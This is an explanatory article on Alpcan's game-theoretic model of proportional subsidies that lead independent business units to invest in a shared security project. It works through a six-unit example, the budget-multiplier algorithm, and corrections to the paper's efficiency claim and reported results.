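# Subsidies That Get Independent Business Units to Invest in Shared Security Projects

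## Why do independent units invest too little in a shared security project?

A shared security project is protective work, such as a monitoring system for a whole company's network, that succeeds only if several parts of an organisation contribute money and staff. These parts are often self-governing units, such as a company's divisions, a government's agencies or the member states of an international body, and each decides how much to contribute in its own interest. Economic models predict that the total will often fall short of what the project needs. One remedy is for a central body to pay each unit a subsidy that grows with its investment, which changes the unit's financial incentives but leaves the decision to the unit. Such subsidies are a subject of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, and in particular of mechanism design, the study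 of which rules would lead self-interested parties to a chosen outcome.

Tansu Alpcan's *Incentive Games and Mechanisms for Risk Management* (2010) works out the remedy for a large company whose six business units share computer systems and together make one product. A risk manager at headquarters starts a project to harden the product's systems against attack. The units have to give accurate information about their business and networks during the project, and afterwards assign people to keep the new system running. Each unit sees some value in this, but left alone, the units may contribute too little for the project to work. Alpcan expects a system without their real cooperation to fail because of "bureaucracy, enterprise politics, and delaying tactics". The risk manager cannot tell a unit how much to invest, but has a monthly or yearly budget for helping the units, either in cash or by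 lending staff and expertise.

Alpcan intends the same model to cover government agencies under a central executive and countries in an international organisation under its general secretary. The assumption that the centre cannot give orders fits countries better than company divisions, because a headquarters can usually replace a division's head, while a general secretary has no such power over a country. A division's freedom is therefore a matter of custom and convenience.

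### One unit's choice

Unit i invests an amount x_i in the project. This costs the unit β_i x_i and gives it a private benefit U_i, which is its own gain from better security. Private benefit has diminishing returns, so the first guard on the door does more good than the tenth. Without a subsidy, the unit chooses x_i to maximize U_i − β_i x_i. A subsidy would add p_i x_i to the unit's gains.

In Alpcan's example the first unit has a private benefit of 0.9 ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a cost of 3. Suppose it is investing 0.2 and thinks of going to 0.3. The extra 0.1 costs 0.3 and brings a benefit of 0.9 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.36, so the step pays. Going on from 0.3 to 0.4 costs another 0.3 but brings only about 0.26, so the unit stops. Calculus gives the stopping point exactly. The benefit of a little more investment is 0.9/x, the cost is 3, and the two are equal at x =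 0.3. (The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the benefit itself comes out negative here. That does no harm, because only differences between one level of investment and another affect the choice.)

Game theorists call 0.3 the unit's best response, the choice that serves it best given what everyone else is doing. When every unit plays its best response to the others, their investments form a Nash equilibrium. No unit can gain by changing its investment alone, so analysts use the equilibrium to predict what self-interested units will invest. The result may not be good for anyone. Alpcan's assumptions about benefits and costs guarantee that at least one equilibrium exists. Having only one requires a further condition, which holds, roughly, when each unit's returns depend mostly on its own investment.

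In the six-unit example, the equilibrium is easy to find because each unit's private benefit depends only on its own investment. A unit that invests x gets a benefit of the form α ln x at a cost of 3x, so it invests α/3 whatever the others do. The risk manager scores the project with a collective objective F, here a weighted sum of the six investments, and counts the project as a success if F exceeds 2.5. The figures with no subsidy are as follows.

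| Unit | Private benefit (α) | Weight in the project | Investment without subsidy | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.233 | 0.093 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.267 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.020 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.133 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 1.200 | 0.520 |

The project reaches about a fifth of its target. Alpcan invented the numbers, since few organisations publish theirs, so the size of the gap is an illustration, not an estimate. The units invest too little in total, and the investment is also badly distributed among them. Unit 4 invests more than unit 3, although the same investment by unit 3 does two and a half times as much for the project.

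### Two causes of underinvestment

The units in the table underinvest only because none of them cares about F. Unit 1 has the largest weight in the project, but that weight doesn't affect how much it chooses to spend. No unit is free riding, because one unit's spending does nothing for another's security. Each unit already maximises its private benefit less its cost, so the sum over all six is also at its maximum. The units invest too little only for the risk manager's purposes, so the argument for a subsidy is only as good as the claim that F measures something the organisation needs.

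The other cause is spillover, the benefit or harm that one unit's security decision brings to other units. A unit may care about the outcome and still invest too little, because part of the benefit goes to units that do not pay for it. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives a simple example in which several people build a city wall, and the city's chance of holding out depends on their total effort. Each builder weighs the cost of another hour's work against the city's value to that builder alone. Total effort in equilibrium is therefore always below the best level for the group, and the one builder with the highest benefit relative to cost does all the work. Adding more builders makes the shortfall worse. If they are all alike, their total effort stays the same as their number grows, while the best total rises.

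Spillovers do not always cause underinvestment. When a shared project is only as secure as its weakest part, identical units can reach an equilibrium that is also best for the group, because any unit that invests less reduces security for all of them. They can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium, where each matches the others' low investment.

Besides encouraging free riding, spillover can discourage firms from investing because they expect others to neglect their defences. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this effect in *Interdependent Security* (2003). A Brookings Institution policy brief they wrote with Peter Orszag, also called *Interdependent Security* (2002), illustrates it with a fictitious firm, Be-Safe. The firm has two independent divisions with a plant each, and a catastrophic accident at either plant would bankrupt it. If Division 1 were the whole company, spending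 on safety would free its employees from the risk of bankruptcy. If Division 2 neglects safety, the same spending leaves them exposed to an accident they cannot prevent. Division 1 then gets a smaller benefit for the same cost, so it has less reason to spend, and Division 2 can reason the same way about Division 1.

Varian's idle builder invests too little because others will do the work, while a Be-Safe division invests too little because others won't. This matters for raising investment, since getting one unit to invest more makes the builder less willing to invest and the division more willing.

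One part of a company can destroy the whole. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* describes how the conduct of a fairly independent office in Houston brought down the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and how a single trader in Singapore destroyed Barings Bank. These cases provide little evidence on whether the other units had cut back on their own precautions because they shared this risk, as the theory predicts.

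Some spillovers lead to too much investment, because a firm that strengthens its own defences may simply send the attacker to a neighbour. Aron Laszka, Mark Felegyhazi and Levente Buttyan report in *A Survey of Interdependent Information Security Games* that most models leave this effect out, partly because it is hard to observe without knowing what attackers want. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) argues that defenders overspend on private defence, each trying not to be the easiest target, and underspend on pooling warning signs across organisations, which no defender can do alone. It derives the overspending from a formal model, but infers the underspending by analogy with its results for a single defender, without a formal game between organisations. The argument suggests that underinvestment is the likely problem for joint projects, and that a risk manager who paid units to harden only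 their own perimeters might worsen the overspending.

Spillover also gives a different justification for a subsidy. When units protect one another and are reasonably alike, all of them can benefit if all invest somewhat more, so intervening is justified even by the units' own valuation. Alpcan describes the result of leaving units to themselves as a tragedy of the commons, in which people who each act sensibly ruin a shared resource. The term fits units that affect one another, but it fits the six-unit example badly because only the project loses there.

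### Three tests for a remedy

Alpcan sets three tests for any scheme, or mechanism, by which the risk manager might change the units' choices.

A scheme is efficient if it achieves the manager's goal as far as the budget allows. The goal may be a collective objective such as F or the sum of the units' private benefits. This definition is narrower than the usual one in economics because the budget is only a limit on spending, and the definition does not cover whether the money would have done more good elsewhere.

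Preference-compatibility means that the subsidies make the manager's preferred outcome a Nash equilibrium. Each unit then does its part because that minimises its own costs, so the scheme does not depend on orders or goodwill.

A scheme is strategy-proof if no unit can gain by misrepresenting itself. This matters because in Alpcan's model the manager can observe how much each unit invests and what that costs, but not the unit's private benefits. If the manager set subsidies by asking units about these benefits, a unit could misreport them to get a better rate. Alpcan assumes that units may do this but otherwise follow the rules, that each acts alone, and that the manager is honest.

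In *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026), a manager steers the users of a network with taxes and subsidies that must also satisfy two conditions. Budget balance requires all payments to sum to zero, and voluntary participation requires every user to be at least as well off inside the scheme as outside it. A pure subsidy cannot satisfy budget balance because the manager pays out money and collects none. Voluntary participation is easier to satisfy, because a unit whose benefit depends only on its own investment can always carry on as before and keep the payment.

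### Where the idea comes from

Kunreuther and Heal believed in 2003 that nobody had examined the problem they called interdependent security. In their main example, an airline that screens every bag it checks in can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from a less careful airline, as happened to Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Each airline in their model either invests in screening or doesn't, and if the airlines are identical, they can end up with all of them investing or none. The remedies they listed included fines and subsidies, along with insurance, liability, inspections and regulation.

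*You Only Die Once* (2003), a second paper by the same two economists, extended the analysis to firms with different risks and costs and applied it to the units of a single organisation facing bankruptcy. It traced underinvestment to three features: a disaster that can happen only once, a risk that depends on what others do, and an element of chance. Their later chapter *Interdependencies within an organization* (2009) argued that a company division's incentive to reduce risk depends on what it expects the other divisions to do.

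Alpcan came instead from network engineering, where researchers had used game theory to divide capacity among competing users. With Tamer Başar he wrote a textbook, *Network Security* (2011), which treats security as a problem of allocating limited resources under the influence of incentives. Its chapter on risk management briefly takes a view similar to the 2010 paper's, but Alpcan says it doesn't address whether units would tell the truth. The paper covers that question and adds a manager with a fixed budget.

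The two lines of work overlap less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Laszka and colleagues define an interdependent security game as one in which each player's risk depends on the investments of at least some of the others. The six-unit example does not meet that definition, but Alpcan's general model does, because it lets one unit's investment count towards another's protection. Both lines remain active. *BRAID* (2026) offers a faster way to compute equilibria when many agents affect one another, and one of its uses is designing incentives. *Optimal Subsidy Design for Productive Investment across Markets* (2026) studies productive investment rather than security, but its regulator is in much the same position as Alpcan's risk manager, with limited funds to divide and no way to influence what firms invest except through subsidies.

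## How does a subsidy proportional to investment work?

Alpcan's remedy is to pay unit i a subsidy of p_i x_i, proportional to its investment x_i, where the risk manager chooses the rate p_i for that unit. The rate applies to everything the unit invests, including what it would have invested anyway. The manager has to choose the rates so that the units' self-interested responses benefit the project as much as possible while total payments stay within the budget.

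### How a unit responds to its rate

A unit chooses the investment that makes its net cost as low as possible. Net cost is what the unit spends, less its private benefit and its subsidy:

J_i = β_i x_i − U_i − p_i x_i

As before, the unit stops where a little more investment brings only as much benefit as it costs, but the cost is now the cost after the subsidy:

∂U_i/∂x_i = β_i − p_i

The term on the left is the marginal private benefit, the extra benefit per unit of further investment. The subsidy works as a discount, so a business unit with a cost of 3 and a subsidy rate of 1 behaves as if its cost were 2. Because returns diminish, the business unit has only one best level of investment at any given rate. The condition applies to a price-taking business unit, one that treats its rate as fixed when it decides how much to invest.

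In the six-unit example, unit 1 has a marginal benefit of 0.9/x and a cost of 3, so it invests 0.9/(3 − p) when the subsidy rate is p.

| Subsidy rate | Net cost per unit of investment | Investment | Subsidy paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.80 | 4.50 |

Raising the rate from 1 to 2 doubles the investment but quadruples the payment, because the higher rate applies to a larger investment. Paying this unit alone a rate of 2.5 would exceed Alpcan's whole budget of 3. At a rate of 3, investing would be free, and the unit would have no reason to stop short of its maximum investment. The manager therefore has to keep each unit's rate below that unit's cost.

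A fixed grant would not have this effect. If the manager gave unit 1 the 1.80 that it would earn at a rate of 2, the grant would lower the unit's net cost by the same amount whatever it invested, so the unit would still invest only 0.30. A real unit that was short of cash might spend some of the grant on the project, but the units in Alpcan's model are never short of cash. They underinvest because investing more isn't worth the cost to them, and only a payment tied to the additional investment can change that.

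*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) studies the same payment, a term p_i x_i that a planner adds to each agent's costs. The term is written as a charge, so a subsidy is a negative rate. The paper proves that rates and actions correspond one to one, unless an agent is already at the limit of its range. An agent responds more strongly to the rate where its marginal cost changes more slowly. In the subsidy problem, a unit whose marginal benefit drops steeply after the first few precautions will hardly react to a higher rate.

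Because of this one-to-one link, the manager could decide how much each unit should invest and then calculate the rate that makes the unit want to invest that much. For unit 1 to invest 0.9, for instance, the rate has to be 3 − 0.9/0.9 = 2. The calculation uses the unit's private benefit, which Alpcan's manager doesn't know. Vasileiou and colleagues' planner learns the agents' preferences by alternating trial payments with payments based on the best estimate so far. Alpcan's manager doesn't estimate preferences or set a target for any individual unit.

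The logarithm in the six-unit example also settles how much of the subsidy reaches the project. Unit 1's own spending after the subsidy is (3 − p)x, which comes to 0.9 at every rate in the table. The unit goes on spending exactly what it spent before and puts the entire subsidy on top. Other benefit curves behave differently. Take three units that each invest 0.30 at a cost of 3, and halve their net cost to 1.5:

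- With a logarithmic benefit, investment doubles to 0.60 and the unit's own spending stays at 0.90.
- With a benefit that grows as the square root of investment, investment rises to 1.20 and own spending doubles to 1.80.
- With a benefit of the form −a/x, which levels off quickly, investment rises only to 0.42 and own spending falls to 0.64.

The third unit uses part of the subsidy to replace its own money. All three curves have diminishing returns, as Alpcan assumes, so the theory alone doesn't determine whether a subsidy will lead a unit to spend more or less of its own money. In the six-unit example, the subsidy leaves that amount unchanged.

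### How the risk manager sets the rates

The manager wants the collective objective F to be as large as possible, with total subsidies no higher than the budget B:

maximise F(x) subject to Σ p_i x_i ≤ B

Alpcan solves this with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device that turns a limit into a price. Instead of treating the budget as a wall, the manager maximises F + λ(B − Σ p_i x_i), so that each unit of subsidy counts as a loss of λ in the project's score. At the maximum, a small change in any x_i should leave this expression unchanged, which requires ∂F/∂x_i = λp_i. Rearranging gives the rule for the subsidy rate:

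p_i = (∂F/∂x_i) / λ

The numerator is business unit i's marginal contribution, the rate at which F rises as i invests more. The denominator λ, the budget multiplier, is the same for every business unit, so raising it lowers all the subsidy rates by the same percentage. The derivation holds each rate fixed while the investment varies, although the manager can change an investment only by changing its rate. Whether the rule makes the best use of the budget depends on this simplification.

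Under this rule, the subsidy rates are proportional to the units' marginal contributions. Extra investment by unit 1 helps the project eight times as much as the same amount from unit 6, so unit 1's rate is eight times as high, whatever the budget. The units' costs and private benefits affect the rates only through λ, because they determine how much the units invest and therefore how much the manager has to pay. More investment never lowers F, so the manager has no reason to hold money back, and the right λ makes the subsidies add up to exactly B.

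Other models use the same payment but set the rates differently. In *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), an operator moves each player's rate towards the difference between the marginal cost of the player's action to the whole system and its marginal cost to the player. The rate then compensates for the harm or benefit that the player brings to others, and it can be a tax or a subsidy. The operator doesn't have to keep the payments within a budget. Alpcan's rate depends only on the unit's marginal contribution to the project, scaled to the money available, so two units with equal marginal contributions get the same rate even if one of them would have invested a lot without help.

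An economic model in *Network Interventions* (Dasaratha and Shah, 2026) is closer to the risk manager's position. A planner has a fixed budget to subsidize each agent's effort and the links between agents, such as research partnerships between firms. Her goal can be any function that rises with the agents' efforts, and she picks the subsidy rates that give the best result after everyone has responded. Choosing these rates is harder than applying a formula, partly because a new subsidy can raise other agents' efforts and so make the existing subsidies more expensive. The planner also needs full knowledge of the agents' payoffs, whereas Alpcan's rule needs only an estimate of each unit's marginal contribution and a way to find λ.

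### The six-unit example with a subsidy

Because F in Alpcan's example is a weighted sum, a unit's marginal contribution is simply its weight γ_i, and its rate is γ_i/λ. (Alpcan's general treatment requires F to have diminishing returns of its own, which a weighted sum lacks. The rule still gives an answer here, and the weights have the convenience of never changing as the project grows.)

Each unit invests α_i/(3 − γ_i/λ), where α_i is the number in front of the logarithm in its private benefit. Multiplying each investment by its rate and requiring the payments to add up to the budget of 3 leaves one equation with one unknown:

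Σ γ_i α_i / (3λ − γ_i) = 3

The solution is λ ≈ 0.391. It gives the following rates and investments.

| Unit | Weight in the project | Subsidy rate | Investment without subsidy | Investment with subsidy | Subsidy received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.04 | 0.300 | 0.941 | 1.923 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.02 | 0.233 | 0.354 | 0.362 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0.200 | 0.348 | 0.445 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.267 | 0.321 | 0.164 |
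| 5 | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.067 | 0.090 | 0.069 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.133 | 0.146 | 0.037 |
| Total | | | 1.200 | 2.200 | 3.000 |

The collective objective F rises from 0.52 to about 1.17. As a check, when F is a weighted sum, the total subsidies B equal F/λ, so F = λB = 0.391 × 3 ≈ 1.17.

Total investment rises by 83 percent, while F more than doubles, because most of the extra investment comes from unit 1, the unit that matters most. Unit 1 triples its investment and receives 64 percent of the budget, consistent with Alpcan's remark that the first unit gets more help than the others. The subsidy also partly corrects the poor distribution of investment that the units choose on their own, since unit 3 now invests slightly more than the less useful unit 4.

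A rate that depends only on usefulness has little effect on a unit with a small private benefit, such as unit 5. Unit 5 has the fourth-highest weight and rate, but the subsidy raises its investment by only 0.023, because its private benefit is so small that it would invest almost nothing without the subsidy. In this example a unit's response is proportional to its α, so the same discount raises unit 1's investment four and a half times as much as it raises unit 5's.

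### Finding the budget multiplier without knowing the units' benefits

Solving for λ takes a few minutes if you know all six values of α. The risk manager doesn't know them and can't count on the units to report them truthfully, so in Alpcan's scheme the manager finds λ by trial and adjustment, announcing rates, observing how the units respond, and changing the rates if the total payment misses the budget.

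The method comes from the management of computer networks, where many users share links of limited capacity. In *Optimization Flow Control—I* (Low and Lapsley, 1999), each link charges a price for its capacity. It raises the price when users want more than it can carry and lowers the price when they want less, while each user sends as much data as is worthwhile at current prices. Nobody has to know the users' preferences, because their behaviour provides all the information needed to set prices. *A Unified Mechanism Design Framework for Networked Systems* (Alpcan, Boche and Naik, 2010) applies the idea to a fixed resource shared among self-interested players.

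In the network version, the network charges all the players one common price, which is enough because they draw on the same resource. If their benefits are logarithmic, the right price is the sum of the α's divided by the capacity. Alpcan's risk manager instead pays the units, each at its own rate. There is no such simple formula for λ, but the loop that adjusts it is much the same, with the budget in place of the capacity. When the units' claims on the budget are too large, λ rises.

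One round of the algorithm has four steps.

1. The manager observes the units' investments and adds up the subsidies due at the current rates.
2. The manager compares the total with the budget and adjusts λ. In the example the change is 0.05 times the gap between the two.
3. The manager estimates each unit's marginal contribution and divides it by the new λ to get the new rate.
4. Each unit works out its best investment at the new rate and moves part of the way there. In the example it covers 70 percent of the distance.

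The partial move in the last step represents inertia. Alpcan uses it to prevent excessive swings and to describe cautious organisations, which seems fair, since few divisions could completely redo their budgets after every meeting. Maheshwari and colleagues give their players the same kind of inertia. They also make the operator's rates change more slowly than the players adjust, arguing that frequent changes often discourage people from taking part. Alpcan revises the rates in every round, as often as the investments, though the small factor of 0.05 limits how much λ changes each time.

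Alpcan starts every unit at an investment of 0.5 and a rate of 0.3, but doesn't state a starting value for λ. A natural choice is 1, the starting price that Boyd suggests for networks in *Decomposition Applications*, a set of Stanford lecture slides on such methods. In the first round, each of the six units is due a subsidy of 0.3 × 0.5, for a total of 0.9, which is 2.1 below the budget. The manager lowers λ by 0.05 × 2.1, from 1 to 0.895. Unit 1's new rate is 0.8/0.895, or 0.89, and unit 6's is 0.11. At its new rate, unit 1 would like to invest 0.43, and it moves 70 percent of the way there from 0.5, to 0.45.

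Unit 1 cuts its investment in this round, even though its rate has almost tripled, because 0.5 was more than it wanted to invest in the first place. Later rounds pull it back up:

| Round | λ | Unit 1's rate | Unit 1's investment | Total subsidies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 1.36 | 0.53 | 1.32 |
| 7 | 0.399 | 2.00 | 0.85 | 2.72 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 2.07 | 0.96 | 3.07 |
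| 11 | 0.392 | 2.04 | 0.94 | 3.00 |

By round 11 the loop has reached the solution of the equation, without the manager ever using a value of α. Alpcan reports that the process settles in 10 to 15 rounds, which this calculation supports, and proves that an idealised, continuous version of the loop converges. With a round every week or two, Alpcan estimates that the process takes three to six months, which is a long time if the project is urgent.

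The calculation departs from the printed algorithm in one respect. Alpcan's formula for adjusting λ is

λ(n+1) = λ(n) + κ [Σ p_i x_i − B]⁺

where κ is the factor of 0.05 and the raised plus sign means that a negative number in the brackets counts as zero. Overspending then raises λ, but underspending leaves it where it is, so λ can never fall. If the manager starts at 1, as above, λ stays at 1 for ever. The subsidies settle at 0.65 out of a budget of 3, and F reaches only 0.65.

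Starting with a low λ doesn't help. If λ starts at 0.3, unit 1's rate jumps to 2.67 in the first round and the subsidies due reach 7.4, well over twice the budget. The manager responds by raising λ to 0.52, which is too high. It can't come down again, so the subsidies settle at about 1.7.

In the standard version, which Boyd sets out, the plus sign applies to the whole new price and only keeps it from becoming negative, so the price can fall as well as rise. The 2010 network paper by Alpcan and colleagues omits the plus sign, and its price can also fall. The rounds in the table follow the standard version, and anyone using Alpcan's algorithm should do the same. It is also safer to start with a high λ and let the rates climb. If the manager started the standard version at 0.3, the first adjustment would push λ to 0.195 and unit 1's rate to 4.1. That is above the unit's cost of 3, so it would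 want to invest without limit.

In round 9 the subsidies come to 3.07, slightly over the budget. Boyd notes that methods of this type often exceed the limit along the way and are only sure to respect it in the end. Alpcan describes the algorithm as running until the end of an iteration or negotiation, and in the example the manager and the units' representatives meet every week or two to review progress. If these meetings are only for planning and the manager pays after the figures settle, the overshoot is harmless, but a manager who pays in every round needs a way to stay within a strict budget. Boyd's slides handle the corresponding problem in networks by scaling down the flows through an overloaded link, and a risk manager could similarly cut all payments in a round by the same percentage.

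The loop reduces what the manager has to know, but the manager must still see each unit's actual investment, which Alpcan considers realistic because units have to reveal it to be paid. The manager must also estimate marginal contributions, since the exact form of F may be unknown at the start. In the later *Dynamic Incentives for Risk Management*, Alpcan (2012) assumed that both the manager and the units learn what the investments achieve only afterwards.

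Alpcan argues that the loop is also strategy-proof, because a unit that invests anything other than its best amount in a round raises its own cost in that round. The argument applies only within a single round, so it doesn't cover a unit that accepts a small loss now to get a better rate later.

### The mismatch with the reported result

In Alpcan's printed numbers, the subsidy raises F from 0.52 to 1.17, which is still less than half the success threshold of 2.5. By these numbers, the project falls short with or without the subsidy, but Alpcan reports that the subsidy lifts F past the threshold.

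No division of a budget of 3 among these six units can get F to 2.5, so the difference doesn't come from the choice of rates or from the way the manager searches for λ. With logarithmic benefits, each unit's own spending after the subsidy equals its α, whatever its rate. The six α's add up to 3.6 and the manager adds at most 3, so total spending on the project can't exceed 6.6 once the units have settled. At a cost of 3 for each unit of investment, 6.6 buys a total investment of 2.2. Even if unit 1, which has the highest weight, could supply all of it, F would be 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76.

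The proportional rule could reach 2.5 with more money. It would need a λ of about 0.303 and subsidies of about 8.2, which is 2.7 times Alpcan's budget.

Changing the cost has a similar effect. If each unit of investment costs 1 instead of 3, with everything else unchanged, the same steps give an F of 1.56 without the subsidy and 3.52 with it. The threshold of 2.5 lies between the two, as in Alpcan's account. But the paper lists a cost of 3 for all six units, and this match doesn't establish that the reported results used a cost of 1.

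F is 2.26 times as large with the subsidy whether the cost is 1 or 3, because cutting the cost to a third triples every investment, with and without the subsidy. But the mismatch undermines the claim that a budget of 3 is enough to make this project succeed. Whether the budget is enough matters more to a real risk manager than the relative gain, and it depends heavily on β, the number in the model that an organisation is most likely to find in its own accounts.

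## Does the rule get the most out of a limited budget?

Alpcan says it does. According to Proposition 2 of the 2010 paper, any solution of the scheme is preference-compatible and efficient, which here means that F is as large as the budget allows. The claim of preference compatibility is sound, because the units choose their own investments. The efficiency claim depends on the simplification in the derivation, which holds each subsidy rate fixed while the investment varies.

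A manager cannot get more investment from a unit at its current subsidy rate, because the unit has already invested all it wants to at that rate. The manager can get more only by raising the rate, and the higher rate then applies to everything the unit invests.

### What more investment costs the manager

Raising unit 1's subsidy rate from 1 to 2 adds 0.45 of investment and costs the manager another 1.35. Of that, 0.90 is the subsidy on the new investment, and 0.45 comes from paying the higher rate on the investment unit 1 was already making. The manager therefore pays 3 for each unit of added investment, although the rate never goes above 2.

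The general result takes three steps. A unit whose private benefit depends only on its own investment stops where U_i' = β_i − p_i, with U_i' its marginal private benefit. To get an investment of x_i, the manager must therefore set the rate at p_i = β_i − U_i'(x_i). The payment to the unit is then

T_i(x_i) = p_i x_i = β_i x_i − x_i U_i'(x_i)

Differentiating gives the cost to the budget of a little more investment:

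dT_i/dx_i = β_i − U_i' − x_i U_i'' = p_i − x_i U_i''

U_i'' is the rate at which the marginal benefit changes, and it is negative because returns diminish. The term −x_i U_i'' is therefore positive, and it is the cost of the raise on what the unit already invests. Maximising F + λ(B − Σ T_i) gives, for every unit that receives a subsidy,

∂F/∂x_i = λ(p_i − x_i U_i'')

Alpcan's condition has only λp_i on the right-hand side. The same effect occurs in labour markets, where a large employer that must raise its wage to attract one more worker must also pay the higher wage to its existing staff.

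In the six-unit example, where a business unit's benefit is α ln x, the subsidy rate is 3 − α/x and raising it costs the manager α/x per extra unit of investment. These always add up to 3, so each extra unit of investment costs the manager 3, whichever business unit it comes from and whatever the current rate. The manager should therefore buy more investment from unit 1, where it does the most for the project.

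If unit 1 gets the whole budget of 3, its rate is 2.31 and it invests 1.30, while the other five invest what they would without a subsidy. F is then 1.32, compared with 1.17 under Alpcan's rule and 0.52 with no subsidy, so the rule achieves about 82 percent of the improvement possible with this budget. Raising F to 2.5 would take a budget of about 7.4, compared with 8.2 under the rule.

Giving the whole budget to one unit would be odd advice for a project that is supposed to need all six. This result follows from scoring the project as a weighted sum, which lets investment by unit 1 replace investment by any other unit. If each unit's contribution had diminishing returns, as Alpcan's general treatment assumes, the best allocation would usually be more spread out. The corrected condition would still apply, and the rule would still generally fail to satisfy it.

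### When the rule is right

The rule needs no correction if no unit would invest without a subsidy and all units respond to their rates with the same constant elasticity η. Elasticity is the percentage by which investment rises when the rate rises by 1 percent. The marginal cost of getting more investment from unit i is then p_i(1 + 1/η), where p_i pays for the added investment and p_i/η pays for the higher rate on existing investment. The factor in brackets is the same for all units, so the budget multiplier absorbs it and the rates match Alpcan's rule, even if the units differ in size.

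Alpcan's units are far from this case. At the rates the rule sets, a 1 percent increase in the subsidy rate raises unit 1's investment by about 2.1 percent and unit 6's by about 0.1 percent. Unit 6 would invest most of that money anyway, so nearly all of the extra subsidy from a higher rate is wasted on it.

Alpcan also describes a mechanism in which the manager maximises the sum of the units' private benefits instead of F. In the example, the same shortcut doesn't change this mechanism's subsidies. Under the rule, every unit receives the same percentage of its cost, about 45 percent with a budget of 3, and the corrected condition gives the same percentage. The two percentages match whenever the units' benefits are independent and their investments respond to cost with the same constant elasticity.

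To use the corrected condition for F, the manager needs to know how strongly each unit responds to its rate. Alpcan's rule was designed to avoid needing this information, but the manager already changes the rates in every round and can learn some of it by watching what the units do. The cost of the raise equals a unit's investment divided by its response to a small change in rate. Inertia would make estimates of that response less accurate, and a unit that foresaw how the manager would use them could respond strategically.

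### Paying for what units would do anyway

Extra investment is investment that a unit would not have made without the subsidy. The following figures show how much of each unit's payment under Alpcan's rule goes to investment the unit would have made anyway.

| Unit | Subsidy received | Paid for investment it would have made anyway | Share of its subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | 0.61 | 32% |
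| 2 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 57% |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 83% |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 74% |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 91% |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.33 | 44% |

About 44 percent of the budget subsidizes investment that the units would have made anyway. This share is highest for the units with the lowest subsidy rates, because a small discount adds little investment. If unit 1 got the whole budget, the share would fall to 23 percent.

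Total investment rises by exactly 1.00, at a cost of 3.00, the whole budget. The manager does not lose the 1.33 that the units save on their old investment, because they put it into new investment. Concentrating the budget on unit 1 also raises total investment by 1.00, and F is higher in that case only because all of the increase comes from the most useful unit.

### Elasticity and the units' own money

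The units spend their savings on the project because a logarithmic benefit keeps each unit's own outlay the same at every rate. Whether another benefit curve does so depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which investment rises when its net cost falls by 1 percent. (It differs from η above, which measures the response to the subsidy rate.)

When the elasticity is 1, as with a logarithmic benefit, investment grows by the same factor as its cost to the unit falls, so the unit's own spending stays the same. When it is above 1, as with a benefit that grows as the square root of investment, investment grows faster, so the subsidy draws in more of the unit's money. When it is below 1, as with a benefit of the form −a/x, the subsidy partly replaces the unit's own money.

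If a unit's elasticity is a constant ε, a small increase in its investment costs the manager p_i + (β_i − p_i)/ε per unit added. With a cost of 3 and an elasticity of 2, this starts at 1.5 for the first small subsidy and climbs towards 3 as the subsidy rate rises. With an elasticity of one half it starts at 6, so the manager initially pays twice the cost of the added investment.

A higher elasticity also brings the rule nearer to the best result. If the six units' unsubsidized investments are the same as before but their elasticity is 2, the rule raises F to 1.54. Spending the whole budget on unit 1, which is again the best use of it, raises F to 1.65, still well below 2.5.

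Alpcan's use of logarithms assumes an elasticity of 1. The closest measurements come from business research, which governments subsidise for a similar reason, since some of the benefit goes to others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), older studies put the elasticity of research spending at about 1, and recent ones put it between 2 and 4. If security spending responded like that, a subsidy would bring in a good deal of the units' own money.

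Wages make up about 70 percent of the spending that qualifies for the US research credit, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a company might use the credit to pay its researchers more for the same work. Measured spending would then increase without any more research. Likewise, if a division gave its security staff a raise, a risk manager who sees only x_i could not tell the raise from more investment in security.

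### Paying only above a baseline

One way to stop paying for old investment is to set a baseline b_i for each unit and pay p_i(x_i − b_i) for investment above it and nothing for investment below it. This reduces the payment but keeps the unit's marginal incentive the same, because additional investment above the baseline still earns the full rate.

*Tax Policy* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for the US Congress, illustrates the saving with a company that would spend $1,000 on research without a credit and $1,100 with a 20 percent credit. A credit on all its research costs the government $220, while a credit only on research above a perfect baseline of $1,000 costs $20. Both give the company the same $20 reward for the additional $100. A ceiling on the payment, which a manager with a tight budget might prefer, can remove that incentive.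 If the credit stops at $80, the company collects $80 for research it was already doing and has no reason to do more.

With perfect baselines, Alpcan's rule would raise F in the six-unit example to 1.55 for the same budget of 3, and the best rates would raise it to 1.56. The rule is nearly optimal here because the investment that earns a subsidy starts from zero, as it does in the case where the rule is exact. The baselines matter far more than the choice of rates, but to set them the manager has to know what each unit would have done without the subsidy.

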